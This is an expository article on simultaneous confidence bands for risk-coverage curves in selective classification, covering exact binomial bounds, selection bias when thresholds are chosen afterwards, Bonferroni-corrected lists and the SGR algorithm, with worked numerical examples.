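# Simultaneous confidence bands for risk-coverage curves

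## Risk, coverage and the curve estimated from labelled cases

A risk-coverage curve describes a system that can decide a case itself or hand it to a human. For each share of cases the system could keep, the curve gives the error rate among those cases. A simultaneous confidence band is a curve of upper bounds computed from a limited number of labelled cases. With a stated probability, it lies on or above the true error rate at every point at once. People need such a band because they usually choose where on the curve to run a system after looking at an estimate of the curve, while the textbook confidence bound for an error rate assumes they chose beforehand.

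*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents for clinical auditing. Each agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and attaches a confidence to its answer. A rule then accepts the answer or sends the case to a clinician. Two of the 16 agent systems had almost the same accuracy when they worked alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the same target of 76% for agent and clinician together, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. That difference depends on how well each system's confidence picks out its own mistakes, so accuracy alone would not have predicted it.

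### Score, threshold, coverage and risk

Each case receives a score S, a number that is higher when the system is more confident. The way of computing it must be fixed before anyone uses the labelled data described below. The user sets a threshold θ. The system keeps a case if S ≥ θ and otherwise defers it. Three quantities follow, all of them probabilities over the population of cases that the system will meet:

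- coverage, φ(θ) = P(S ≥ θ), the share of cases kept;
- the joint error rate, J(θ) = P(error and S ≥ θ), the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong;
- selective risk, R(θ) = P(error | S ≥ θ) = J(θ)/φ(θ), the error rate among the cases kept.

The operating point is the threshold put into use, together with its coverage and selective risk. If a system keeps 60% of cases and errs on 3.5% of those, its joint error rate, the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong, is 2.1%. A hospital counting wrong verdicts per thousand patients needs the joint error rate, while a patient whose case the system has decided needs the selective risk. As the threshold falls, the joint error rate never falls, because keeping more cases cannot remove an error. Selective risk can fall, because the number of kept cases it is divided by also grows, and it does so when the newly kept cases have a lower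 error rate than those already kept.

The idea of refusing doubtful cases goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, which assumed that the probabilities are fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined coverage and risk as above and named the trade-off between them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the scheme to deep networks, with the network's largest output probability as one possible score. They also gave an algorithm, SGR, for choosing a threshold with a guarantee. Conventions still vary. For example, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives "participation" as another name for coverage and uses low scores to mean high confidence.

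### Drawing the curve

Users cannot observe R(θ), so they estimate it from a calibration set of n labelled cases, drawn independently from the same population, on which the system's errors are known. To draw the empirical curve, they sort these cases from the highest score to the lowest. If the first m cases contain k errors, the curve has a point at empirical coverage m/n and empirical risk k/m. Setting the threshold at the m-th score keeps exactly the first m cases if no scores are tied. Moving the threshold between two adjacent observed scores does not change which cases are kept, so the curve has at most n distinct points. No threshold can separate tied cases, so *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) includes or excludes each tied group as a block, which also keeps the labels from influencing the order.

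The running example is an invented system with n = 1,000 calibration cases, 110 of them errors. The user's target risk is α = 5%, the highest selective risk they will accept. They also allow a failure probability of δ = 0.10, the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the guarantee false. A perfect score would rank all 890 correct cases ahead of the errors, so the curve would stay at zero up to 89% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses that ideal ordering as its benchmark and divides a real system's shortfall by cause, including poor ranking and sampling noise.

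The empirical risk is noisiest at the left end of the curve, where few cases are kept. When m cases are kept, one error more or less changes it by 1/m, which is 10 percentage points at m = 10 and 0.1 points at m = 1,000. For a fixed threshold, the standard error of the empirical risk is about √(R(1−R)/m). With a true risk of 2%, this is 2 points when 50 cases are kept and 0.4 points when 1,000 are. If the only error is the third most confident case, the empirical risk is 33% after three cases, 10% after ten and 2% after fifty. An estimate that is too low by chance is harder to notice. With a true risk of 2%, fifty kept cases contain no errors 36% of the time, and the curve then starts out flat at zero.

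A cautious user tends to prefer the low-coverage end of the curve. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports a curve for a language model that reads clinical trials and classifies their results. On 1,218 test questions, the model's 975 most confident answers contain 25 errors, and its 427 most confident contain none. Li computed no confidence interval for either point.

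Most current work that evaluates whole risk-coverage curves reduces each one to a single number, the area under the curve (AURC). Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call it the foremost metric in the field and prove that their estimates of it converge to the true area at a rate of √(ln n / n). On a sample of n cases, the AURC is the average of the empirical risks on the m most confident cases, for m = 1, 2, …, n. An error at rank i therefore counts in every empirical risk from m = i onward and adds (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n) to the area. With n = 1,000, an error on the most confident case adds 0.0075, about eleven times as much as an error at rank 500.

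Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and plot the joint error rate against coverage instead. The same two mistakes differ only by a factor of two in their effect on the area under this curve, the AUGRC. Switching to the AUGRC changed the ranking of the competing scores on five of the six data sets they tried. When a method produces only a single operating point, there is no curve to take the area under, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares risks at matched coverage.

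These areas are measures for comparing systems. Li gives 95% intervals for both, including 0.0082 to 0.0182 for the AURC, but an interval for an area does not bound the risk at the threshold used in practice.

### The exact binomial bound

For one threshold fixed in advance there is a very good answer, and it is old. Suppose the system keeps m calibration cases and errs on k of them. The exact binomial bound is the error rate b that solves

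P(Bin(m, b) ≤ k) = δ,

where Bin(m, b) is the number of heads in m independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b. In words, b is the error rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have probability exactly δ. Any higher rate would make the observation more surprising still, so the bound rules those rates out. If k = m, the bound is 1. The construction comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*.

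Without deferral, a fixed classifier errs on each independent case with the same probability, so its error count is binomial, as Langford (2005) explains in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. With deferral, the number of kept cases, m, is itself random, so Geifman and El-Yaniv condition on it. Once θ is fixed, whether a case passes the threshold depends on that case alone. The cases that pass are therefore independent draws from the population of kept cases, each wrong with probability R(θ), and given m the error count k follows Bin(m, R(θ)). Given any m, the bound fails with probability at most δ, so the same holds on average over m. The argument requires that the threshold be chosen without using the calibration labels.

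For k = 0 the equation has the closed-form solution b = 1 − δ^(1/m). To certify a risk of α is to state that selective risk at a threshold is at most α, using a procedure that is wrong with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.10, b first drops below 5% at m = 45, so certifying a 5% risk requires at least 45 kept cases, even if none of them is an error. For larger k, b can be found by solving the equation numerically or by computing the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the quantile form for image classifiers.

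"Exact" here means only that the bound holds with probability exactly 1 − δ at the least favourable true error rate (Scholz, 2007). At other rates the probability can be somewhat higher, because error counts are whole numbers.

Simpler formulas can be much less accurate. Langford lists one that adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the empirical risk, which gives a looser bound. For 21 errors in 600 cases the bound is 7.9%, against 4.7% from the exact equation. The usual interval of two standard errors either side understates how high the risk could be when errors are rare. With no errors observed its width is zero, even though a finite sample can't establish that the system never makes errors.

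The table shows the full running example. The last column is calculated as if each row's threshold had been chosen in advance and happened to keep the number of cases shown in that row.

| Cases kept, m | Coverage | Errors, k | Empirical risk | Pointwise 90% bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 1.00% | 3.83% |
| 200 | 20% | 2 | 1.00% | 2.64% |
| 300 | 30% | 5 | 1.67% | 3.07% |
| 400 | 40% | 9 | 2.25% | 3.53% |
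| 500 | 50% | 12 | 2.40% | 3.54% |
| 600 | 60% | 21 | 3.50% | 4.67% |
| 700 | 70% | 31 | 4.43% | 5.60% |
| 800 | 80% | 46 | 5.75% | 6.95% |
| 900 | 90% | 70 | 7.78% | 9.05% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 110 | 11.00% | 12.38% |

The first two rows have the same empirical risk, but the bound is more than a percentage point lower in the second, only because it is based on twice as many cases. With 700 cases kept, the empirical risk is below the 5% target but the bound is above it. A system with a true risk of exactly 5% would make 31 or fewer errors in 700 cases about 28% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the system meets the target. With 600 cases kept, the corresponding chance is about 5%, and a user who had fixed that threshold beforehand could certify that it meets the target.

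Selective risk is an average over all the cases kept, so the table does not show the higher error rate faced by whoever receives the marginal cases. The hundred cases between rank 600 and rank 700 contain 10 errors, twice the target rate, but the many easy cases ranked above them bring the average down.

If we treat both thresholds as fixed in advance, the same equation gives 90% bounds for Li's two points of about 0.5% (no errors in 427 answers) and 3.3% (25 errors in 975). Both figures are probably too low, because the questions come from 333 articles, with several questions per article, and answers about the same article are not independent.

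### Pointwise, simultaneous and average guarantees

Write U(θ) for an upper bound computed from the calibration set. A pointwise bound satisfies, for each fixed θ separately,

P(R(θ) ≤ U(θ)) ≥ 1 − δ.

A simultaneous band satisfies

P(R(θ) ≤ U(θ) for every θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In both lines the probability is over the draw of the calibration set, and the true curve R is fixed. Suppose a hundred teams each draw their own 1,000 labelled cases from the same population and use δ = 0.10. With pointwise bounds, about ninety or more teams can be expected to have a correct bound at coverage 30%, and about ninety or more at coverage 70%, but they need not be the same teams. With a simultaneous band, about ninety or more teams can be expected to have a bound that is correct at every threshold. Such a team can choose its threshold θ̂ by any rule, including by inspecting the curve, and if U(θ̂) ≤ α then R(θ̂)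 ≤ α. Pointwise bounds don't allow this free choice, because a team whose bound is correct at one threshold may have an incorrect bound at the one it chooses.

A guarantee that holds on average makes a different kind of promise:

P(error on a new case | the system keeps it at θ̂) ≤ α.

Here the probability is taken over the calibration set and the new case together, and there is no δ. *LEC* (2025) offers a guarantee of this form for selective prediction. The risk may exceed the target for some calibration sets as long as the average does not. Suppose the target is 5% and ten hospitals calibrate separately, all ending up with the same coverage. If eight have a true risk of 4% and two have 9%, the average meets the target, but two hospitals have nearly double the target risk and no way of knowing it. Where coverages differ, the average gives more weight to the hospitals that keep more cases.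 *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes the same limitation for prediction sets, which list several candidate answers. The standard correction controls their miss rate only as an average over all calibration sets of a given size. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) suggests that control with high probability over the calibration data may be more relevant in practice.

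Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, compare the alternatives for deciding which cancer patients are at low enough risk to join a trial of lighter treatment, where, say, at most 10% of participants may suffer an event within three months. They class a threshold chosen from pointwise bounds as a heuristic. They class uniform bands as "high-probability", but these admit few patients, while their average-type method admits many. A hospital that will calibrate once and then treat patients at the resulting threshold gets little reassurance from an average over calibrations it never ran, whereas the high-probability guarantee concerns its own threshold.

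## Why a bound for one threshold fails when the threshold is chosen afterwards

For any one threshold, the pointwise bound falls below the true risk on at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. This happens when the cases above the threshold contain unusually few errors by chance. A user who searches the curve for a low bound favors thresholds with few errors, and is therefore more likely to choose one whose bound is too low than a user who chooses without looking at the curve.

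Suppose the score in the running example were worthless, so that the true selective risk was just over 5% at every threshold. Any claim that some threshold meets the 5% target would be false. A user who fixed one threshold beforehand would make this false claim at most 10% of the time, but a user who computed the bound at ten thresholds and adopted one that passed would make it whenever any of the ten bounds fell below 5%. This is why Sesia and Svetnik call choosing thresholds from pointwise bounds a heuristic.

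Some users apply no margin. The naive rule in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) keeps as many cases as it can while the empirical risk stays within the target. At a threshold with a true risk of exactly 5%, the empirical risk is at or below 5% about half the time, so this rule is unreliable even for a single threshold fixed in advance.

### Independent and nested looks

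If K bounds fail independently, each with probability δ, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − δ)^K.

If k bounds are independent and each fails with probability δ, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − δ)^k. With δ = 0.10, this is 19% for two bounds and 65% for ten. The formula applies when a company tests ten unrelated systems on ten separate test sets and advertises the best.

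Repeating one calibration on fresh data also gives independent results to choose from. Conformal prediction attaches a set of candidate labels to each case and calibrates a threshold so that, on average, the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) simulates someone who calibrates 20 times on independent samples and deploys the version whose sets contain the true label least often. Over 300 trials, those sets contained it 89.2% of the time, against 90.0% for a single calibration. The simulation used the full data pool to pick the version, but someone could make the same choice without it, because the smallest threshold always gives the smallest sets, and these contain the true label least often.

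Papamichalis and colleagues show that the loss is roughly the standard deviation between calibrations times the expected maximum of M standard normal variables, where M is the number of calibrations. This expected maximum is about 1.87 for M = 20. The loss is 0.8 percentage points with 5,000 calibration cases and 2.5 percentage points with 500.

Bounds at different thresholds on a single curve are correlated. The 100 most confident cases are also among the 200 most confident, so unusually few errors in the first 100 tend to lower both bounds. If the error rate is the same throughout, the empirical risks on the m₁ and m₂ most confident cases have a correlation of √(m₁/m₂). This is 0.95 for sets of 900 and 1,000, and 0.32 for sets of 100 and 1,000.

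The overlap reduces the inflation but does not remove it. If one threshold keeps twice as many cases as another, then in a normal approximation both 90% bounds fail together about 5% of the time, compared with 1% for independent bounds. At least one fails about 15% of the time, compared with 19% for independent bounds. With ten sets growing in equal steps, such as the ten rows of the running example, at least one bound fails about 30% of the time instead of 65%. Exact binomial bounds fail somewhat less often than in the approximation, because error counts are whole numbers, but a user with the worthless score would still make a false claim far more than 10% of the time.

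### The curve as a running average

The empirical curve is a running average from left to right, and the empirical risk after m cases is the fraction of those cases that the system got wrong. It falls slightly with every correct case and jumps at every error, so its local low points come at the end of a run of correct cases, just before the next error. Someone looking for a good threshold will naturally pick such a point, although the run may be only luck.

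Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers stop as soon as the results look good. If they test a useless drug at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of patients, they will find a "significant" effect at some point about 19% of the time. The reader of a risk-coverage curve has even more freedom than these researchers, who must decide after each batch without knowing the later results, because the reader sees the whole curve before choosing its best point.

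The law of the iterated logarithm describes what happens if the path gets longer and longer. For independent cases with a constant error rate R, the running average keeps dipping below R by nearly

√(2R(1−R) ln ln m / m),

and it does so again and again, however large m becomes. The margin in a pointwise 90% bound is only about 1.28 × √(R(1−R)/m). Since √(2 ln ln m) eventually exceeds 1.28 or any other constant, a pointwise band read over an ever wider range is certain to fail somewhere. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% only delays this.

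The risk of failure depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest sets of kept cases, because each doubling adds roughly the same chance that the average will stray. Coverage from 10% to 100% spans 3.3 doublings, whatever the size of the calibration set, while the range from 45 kept cases to a million spans more than 14. A reader who considers every point down to some fixed number of cases therefore faces a wider range as the calibration set grows. The margin needed, in standard errors, grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln ln m), which is 1.97 at a thousand cases and 2.29 at a million, so a band that holds everywhere need not be many times wider than a pointwise one.

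This problem occurs in privacy audits. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. To test a claimed limit, an auditor can train many models with and without a particular record, score each model for signs of that record, and guess that the record was used when the score passes a threshold. The auditor then puts exact binomial bounds on the two error rates of these guesses and converts them into a lower bound on the leakage. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many audits try several thresholds and report the highest lower bound without correcting for the choice.

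They simulated 10,000 audits at a 95% confidence level in each of twelve settings where they knew the true leakage. When the best threshold was picked afterwards, the reported bound exceeded the true leakage in at most 3.3% of audits with 100 samples on each side, 3.4% to 9.0% with 1,000, and 13.4% to 19.4% with 10,000. With more data, the bounds were closer to the truth but wrong more often, which would be expected if larger samples offer a wider range of usable thresholds.

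The usual comparison, a false-bound rate of 19.4% against the permitted 5%, understates the effect of picking the best threshold afterwards. Combining two separate bounds is very conservative, and in the same setting a threshold fixed in advance gave a false bound only 0.24% of the time. Picking the best threshold therefore made false bounds about 80 times as common.

Dorseuil and colleagues also recomputed the results of five earlier studies that had picked the best threshold, and found that the lower bounds fell by 5% to 93%. They attribute part of this drop to the valid methods being conservative, so selection bias does not account for all of it.

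### Why the joint error rate is easier to control

For some quantities, pointwise bounds are enough even when the user chooses the threshold afterwards. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves this for systems that return a set of possible answers, such as the diagnoses that a brain scan leaves open. A single parameter controls the size of the sets, and enlarging a set never increases the loss from leaving out the right answer. The risk is therefore monotone, which means it moves in only one direction as the parameter changes.

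The joint error rate J(θ) is monotone too. Suppose the user wants J(θ) to be at most β, which is fixed in advance. The user starts at the highest threshold, where the system keeps nothing, and lowers the threshold while the pointwise bound on J(θ) stays below β. The proof that this works takes four steps.

1. Let θ* be the threshold at which the true joint error rate equals β. (Assume that J is continuous, so that there is one.) Nobody knows where θ* is, but it is a property of the population and does not depend on the calibration set.
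2. If the chosen threshold has a joint error rate above β, it must lie below θ*, because J only grows as the threshold falls.
3. The user must then have passed θ* on the way down, so the bound at θ* was below β, its true value.
4. A pointwise bound is too low at any one fixed threshold with probability at most δ, so the whole procedure fails with probability at most δ.

Only the bound at θ* matters, however many thresholds the user tries. In the running example, with a target of β = 3%, the exact binomial bound is 2.9% for 22 errors in 1,000 cases and just over 3% for 23. The user can therefore lower the threshold until just before the 23rd error, somewhere past the 600th case. The guarantee needs no correction for this search.

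Selective risk has no such shortcut. A fixed limit on the joint error rate does not amount to a fixed limit on selective risk: a joint error rate of 3% means a selective risk of 5% at 60% coverage but 10% at 30% coverage. To keep selective risk within α, the user needs

J(θ) − αφ(θ) ≤ 0.

As the threshold falls, each newly kept error raises the left side in proportion to 1 − α, and each newly kept correct case lowers it in proportion to α. At a target of α = 5%, one error offsets nineteen correct cases. The left side can therefore cross zero more than once. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats selective classification as a non-monotone problem for this reason, and derives its guarantee from how little the chosen threshold moves when the calibration data change slightly.

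A small invented population shows the difficulty. Its most confident tenth contains a type of case on which the system is often confidently wrong.

| Score group | Share of cases | Error rate in group | Coverage if kept down to here | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest | 10% | 8% | 10% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Middle | 50% | 2% | 60% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Lowest | 40% | 12% | 100% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

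If the error rate is constant within each group, selective risk is above 5% at coverages below 20% and again at coverages above 77%, so there is no single θ* that a search must pass before it can choose a threshold with too much risk. A user who searches the whole curve can choose such a threshold at either end, and in a normal approximation the chance that at least one of the bounds at the two crossing points is too low is already about 17%. If the search started at the most cautious threshold, the procedure for the joint error rate would stop at once, because no bound can be below 5% until the system keeps at least 45 cases. Bates and colleagues note that without monotonicity their argument would need a bound that holds uniformly.

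Selective risk can rise as the system defers more, and this may not be rare. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six language models on biomedical questions, and all six had a higher error rate when they answered only the most confident 90% than when they answered everything. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rate was 51.5% at full coverage, 54.2% at 90% and 56.0% at 80%. These results are closer to one observation than to six, because all the models took their confidence from the same separate checking model. On a second set of questions, about scientific claims, deferring lowered every model's error rate. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that selective risk falls as the system defers more if its confidence ranks cases correctly by their chance of error, but a user who needs a guarantee usually cannot know whether the ranking is correct.

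### Three choices that can come late

How much protection a user needs depends on what they leave open until they have seen the labels.

Many users fix the target α and choose only the threshold afterwards. They need the chance of certifying any threshold whose true risk exceeds α to be at most δ, which doesn't require an accurate bound at every point of the curve. For the joint error rate, pointwise bounds give this guarantee, as shown above. For selective risk, the user must either correct for the search or restrict it, for example by testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance (fixed-sequence testing).

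Other users change the target as well. They hoped for 5%, see that 3% would reduce coverage only slightly, and announce 3%. Controlling even the joint error rate now takes more than pointwise bounds, because each target has its own θ* and the user chooses among them after seeing the data. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) studies the corresponding problem for prediction sets. An analyst asks for sets that contain the truth 95% of the time, finds that most of them list both possible answers, and settles for 80%. The standard guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes a level fixed in advance. The paper replaces it with a band that holds for all levels at once, so the analyst can choose any level after seeing the results. An analyst who knows beforehand that they would never accept less than 50% can limit the guarantee to levels of 50% and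 above.

A user who wants to choose both the target and the threshold for selective risk needs a simultaneous band. They can then report the band's bound at the threshold they chose.

The score or the model may also be chosen after seeing the data. A hospital might draw curves for three confidence scores and adopt the score whose curve looks best. A simultaneous band for one score covers every threshold on that score's curve, but it does not account for the choice among three curves. The hospital needs either three bands that hold simultaneously or fresh labelled cases for the chosen score. If it has adjusted a score continuously to fit the calibration labels, there is no short list of candidates to correct for, and fresh cases are the simpler remedy. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that reporting the best of several valid bounds is also a form of selection.

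A bound for one threshold remains valid if the threshold is chosen without using the errors. For example, a hospital might set its threshold to keep 60% of cases because its clinicians have time to review the other 40%. This choice depends on the scores but not the labels, so a low error count cannot have influenced it.

### A bound that survives any choice

The same problem arises in regression, where analysts often try many combinations of explanatory variables, keep one, and report confidence intervals as if they had never considered the others. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, proposed intervals wide enough to hold simultaneously for every coefficient in every model the analyst could have chosen. If all the intervals are correct, the reported ones are too.

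Berk and colleagues base their proof on the fact that the error at the selected item is never larger than the largest error over all the items, which they call the "significant triviality bound". For the same reason, a simultaneous band for a risk-coverage curve stays valid at whichever threshold the user picks. The user does not have to describe the selection rule, or even have one. Berk and colleagues stress that this covers informal choices, such as looking at a plot and changing one's mind, which no formal correction for a specific rule could handle.

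A simultaneous band can be wider than necessary for a user with a simple, known rule for choosing the threshold, because it also covers rules that user would never apply. Berk and colleagues accept that their intervals are usually wider than a particular rule requires, but note that searching for the most significant coefficient, a realistic habit, needs the full width. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows that validity under every selection rule is equivalent to simultaneous validity. For a curve, suppose a band fails somewhere with probability greater than δ. A rule that picks a failing threshold whenever there is one would break the guarantee, so any method that is valid under every rule must be a simultaneous band. No real user could follow such a rule, because it requires knowing the true risk. Methods designed for one particular rule can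 therefore give narrower bounds.

How much the intervals must widen also depends on how many choices the user wants to keep open. With p explanatory variables, the intervals of Berk and colleagues widen at a rate between √(ln p) and √p, depending on how the variables are related. The thresholds on one score are a much smaller family, since each set of kept cases contains the one before it. In both settings, the user can get narrower intervals by ruling out some choices before seeing the labels, for instance every threshold that keeps less than 20% of cases.

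## Bounds over a finite list of thresholds

The simplest simultaneous band covers a short list of thresholds. Before seeing any labels, the user chooses K thresholds. For each one, they compute the exact binomial bound with failure probability δ/K instead of δ. They can then look at all K bounds and adopt any threshold on the list.

Each bound is below the true selective risk with probability at most δ/K. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the K bounds is too low is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which is at most K × δ/K = δ. Dividing δ this way is called the Bonferroni correction. The union bound also holds for dependent events, so the proof works even though the sets of kept cases overlap. If ten bounds failed independently with probability 0.01 each, at least one would fail 9.6% of the time, just under the allowed 10%. Bounds on nested sets tend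 to fail together, so the actual probability is lower and the band is somewhat wider than necessary.

In the running example, K = 10 and δ = 0.10, so each bound has a failure probability of 0.01.

| Cases kept | Errors | Pointwise 90% bound | Bound at level 0.01 | Certifies 5%? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.83% | 6.45% | no |
| 200 | 2 | 2.64% | 4.14% | yes |
| 300 | 5 | 3.07% | 4.31% | yes |
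| 400 | 9 | 3.53% | 4.64% | yes |
| 500 | 12 | 3.54% | 4.51% | yes |
| 600 | 21 | 4.67% | 5.66% | no |
| 700 | 31 | 5.60% | 6.58% | no |
| 800 | 46 | 6.95% | 7.96% | no |
| 900 | 70 | 9.05% | 10.10% | no |
| 1,000 | 110 | 12.38% | 13.51% | no |

The user can certify a 5% risk at 50% coverage but not at 60%, where only the pointwise bound passes.

The shares of δ can be unequal, as long as the user fixes them before seeing the labels and they add up to δ. A user who expected to want 60% coverage could have given the threshold for that coverage a share of 0.06 and split the remaining 0.04 among the other nine. The bound at 60% coverage would then have been 4.9%, low enough to certify.

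The bounds apply only at the listed thresholds. Between two of them, the joint error rate is at most its value at the lower threshold, and coverage is at least its value at the higher one. Even if the user knew both coverages exactly, a selective risk bound of 5.66% at 60% coverage would give a bound of only 5.66% × 60/50 = 6.8% between 50% and 60% coverage. A longer list would narrow the gaps between thresholds but leave a smaller share of δ for each one.

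Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove the result above for language models that abstain when uncertain, but their printed algorithm omits the correction that the proof requires. The proof uses a grid of K thresholds fixed in advance and level δ/K at each. The algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold, at the full δ. Implemented as printed, it gives pointwise bounds and, in the running example, would accept at least 60% coverage. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans the calibration scores with pointwise bounds, but it claims no simultaneous guarantee and measures the resulting error rate on held-out data.

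### When the thresholds are calibration scores

The table treats each threshold as a fixed number that happened to keep exactly 100 cases, or 200, and so on. In practice, people often set the threshold at a ranked calibration score, such as the 500th highest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, for example, takes its candidate thresholds from 100 quantiles of those scores. The threshold then varies with the sample, so the binomial argument for a fixed threshold no longer applies. That argument assumes that whether a case is kept depends only on its own score, but whether it ranks in the top 500 also depends on the other cases' scores. The 500th case is also always kept, because its score is the threshold.

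*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) repairs the argument by omitting that boundary case. Suppose scores are continuous, so there are no ties, and the user has decided in advance to set the threshold at the j-th highest score. The reasoning is then as follows.

1. Let the j-th highest score turn out to be t. The j − 1 cases above it are there only because their scores exceed t, so they behave like independent draws from the population of cases with scores above t.
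2. Each of them is therefore wrong with probability R(t), and their error count follows Bin(j − 1, R(t)).
3. The exact binomial bound computed from these j − 1 cases is too low with probability at most δ/K. This is true for every value of t, so it is also true on average over t.
4. The union bound over the K ranks chosen in advance completes the proof.

The repair loosens the bound only slightly, if at all. In the running example, leaving out the 500th case raises the bound from 4.51% to 4.52% if that case is correct, and lowers it to 4.26% if it is one of the 12 errors.

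Many implementations count the boundary case anyway. This is safe when cases scoring exactly t are wrong at least as often as the average case above t, as they would be with a score that ranks cases well. Counting it can fail when the most confident cases are wrong unusually often. In the invented population with three score groups, selective risk at 30% coverage is 4%, but a case on the boundary is wrong only 2% of the time, so counting it makes the bound slightly too low. The difference seems small in practice. Balaji ran both versions with three confidence scores on each of seven language models, and average coverage never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

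### The certification floor

Dividing δ also raises the number of cases needed to certify anything. At level δ′, the bound for m error-free cases, 1 − δ′^(1/m), is at most α only if

m ≥ ln(1/δ′) / (−ln(1 − α)).

Balaji calls this minimum the certification floor. For α = 5%, it rises from 45 cases at δ′ = 0.10 to 90 at δ′ = 0.01. At δ′ = 0.01, the user needs 130 kept cases if one is wrong and 165 if two are. This is why the first row of the table fails despite an empirical risk of 1%.

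The floor grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so at a 5% target, making the list ten times as long adds about 45 cases. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to decide which answers to mathematics problems to accept, compares two ways of choosing among 125 settings with δ = 0.05. Correcting for all 125 settings leaves 0.0004 for each, which would put the floor at 153 cases for a 5% target. Choosing one setting on separate data leaves the full 0.05 for a single bound, which would lower the floor to 59 cases.

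When labels are scarce, a calibration set can be too small to certify a low risk. Balaji studied scores that predict whether a language model's worked answer to a mathematics problem is correct, using calibration sets of 67 to 158 problems. With 20 candidate ranks and δ = 0.10, certifying a 5% risk requires at least 104 error-free cases, and four of the seven calibration sets had fewer than 104 problems in total. At the 5% target, average coverage was below 0.1% for every score.

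A looser target didn't always help. One model was wrong on about 8.9% of problems, and Balaji set the target at that rate, which the model would meet by answering everything. The model got about seven of the 74 calibration problems wrong, and the floor was 58, so its 58 most confident answers, 78% of the set, all had to be correct.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, which certifies several groups of cases at once, removes groups that are too small to be certified even if they contain no errors. Fewer groups then share δ, so the bounds for the remaining groups are tighter.

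A procedure that almost never issues a certificate can satisfy its guarantee even if the certificates it does issue are often wrong. The guarantee limits the failure probability to δ across all calibration sets, including those where the procedure certifies nothing and so cannot be wrong. Balaji shows that if the procedure issues a certificate with probability P, an issued certificate can be wrong with probability up to δ/P, or up to 1 if P is below δ. In one simulation with 78 calibration cases, the corrected procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those were wrong. Most overshot the target only slightly, with a median true risk 1.11 times the target.

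### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted to search all n calibration scores for a threshold without dividing δ by n. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), runs a binary search:

1. Start at the middle calibration score and compute the exact binomial bound at level δ/⌈log₂ n⌉, where ⌈log₂ n⌉ is the number of halvings needed to search n scores.
2. If the bound is below the target, the threshold passes and the search moves to a lower threshold, which keeps more cases. Otherwise it moves to a higher one.
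3. Halve the remaining range each time, and stop after ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps.

For n = 1,000 the search takes ten steps, so each test uses level 0.01, the same as for the list of ten thresholds. In the running example, the search first tries keeping 500 cases, which passes with a bound of 4.51%. It then tries 750, which fails because these cases include at least the 31 errors in the first 700, so the bound is above 6%. Keeping 625 also fails, because there are at least 21 errors and the bound is at least 5.4%. The search continues from 562 and ends between 50% and 62.5% coverage. It can improve on the fixed list at the same level because it can stop between the listed thresholds.

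As printed, the algorithm returns the threshold from its last step even if that threshold failed. An implementation should return the last one that passed.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. They ran the search on about 5,000 labelled images with δ = 0.001 and evaluated the result on about 5,000 others. For a target risk of 1%, they reported a guarantee at about 78% coverage. The last column below shows the bound recomputed from the kept cases and errors they report.

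| Target risk | Test coverage | Test risk | Published bound | Recomputed bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
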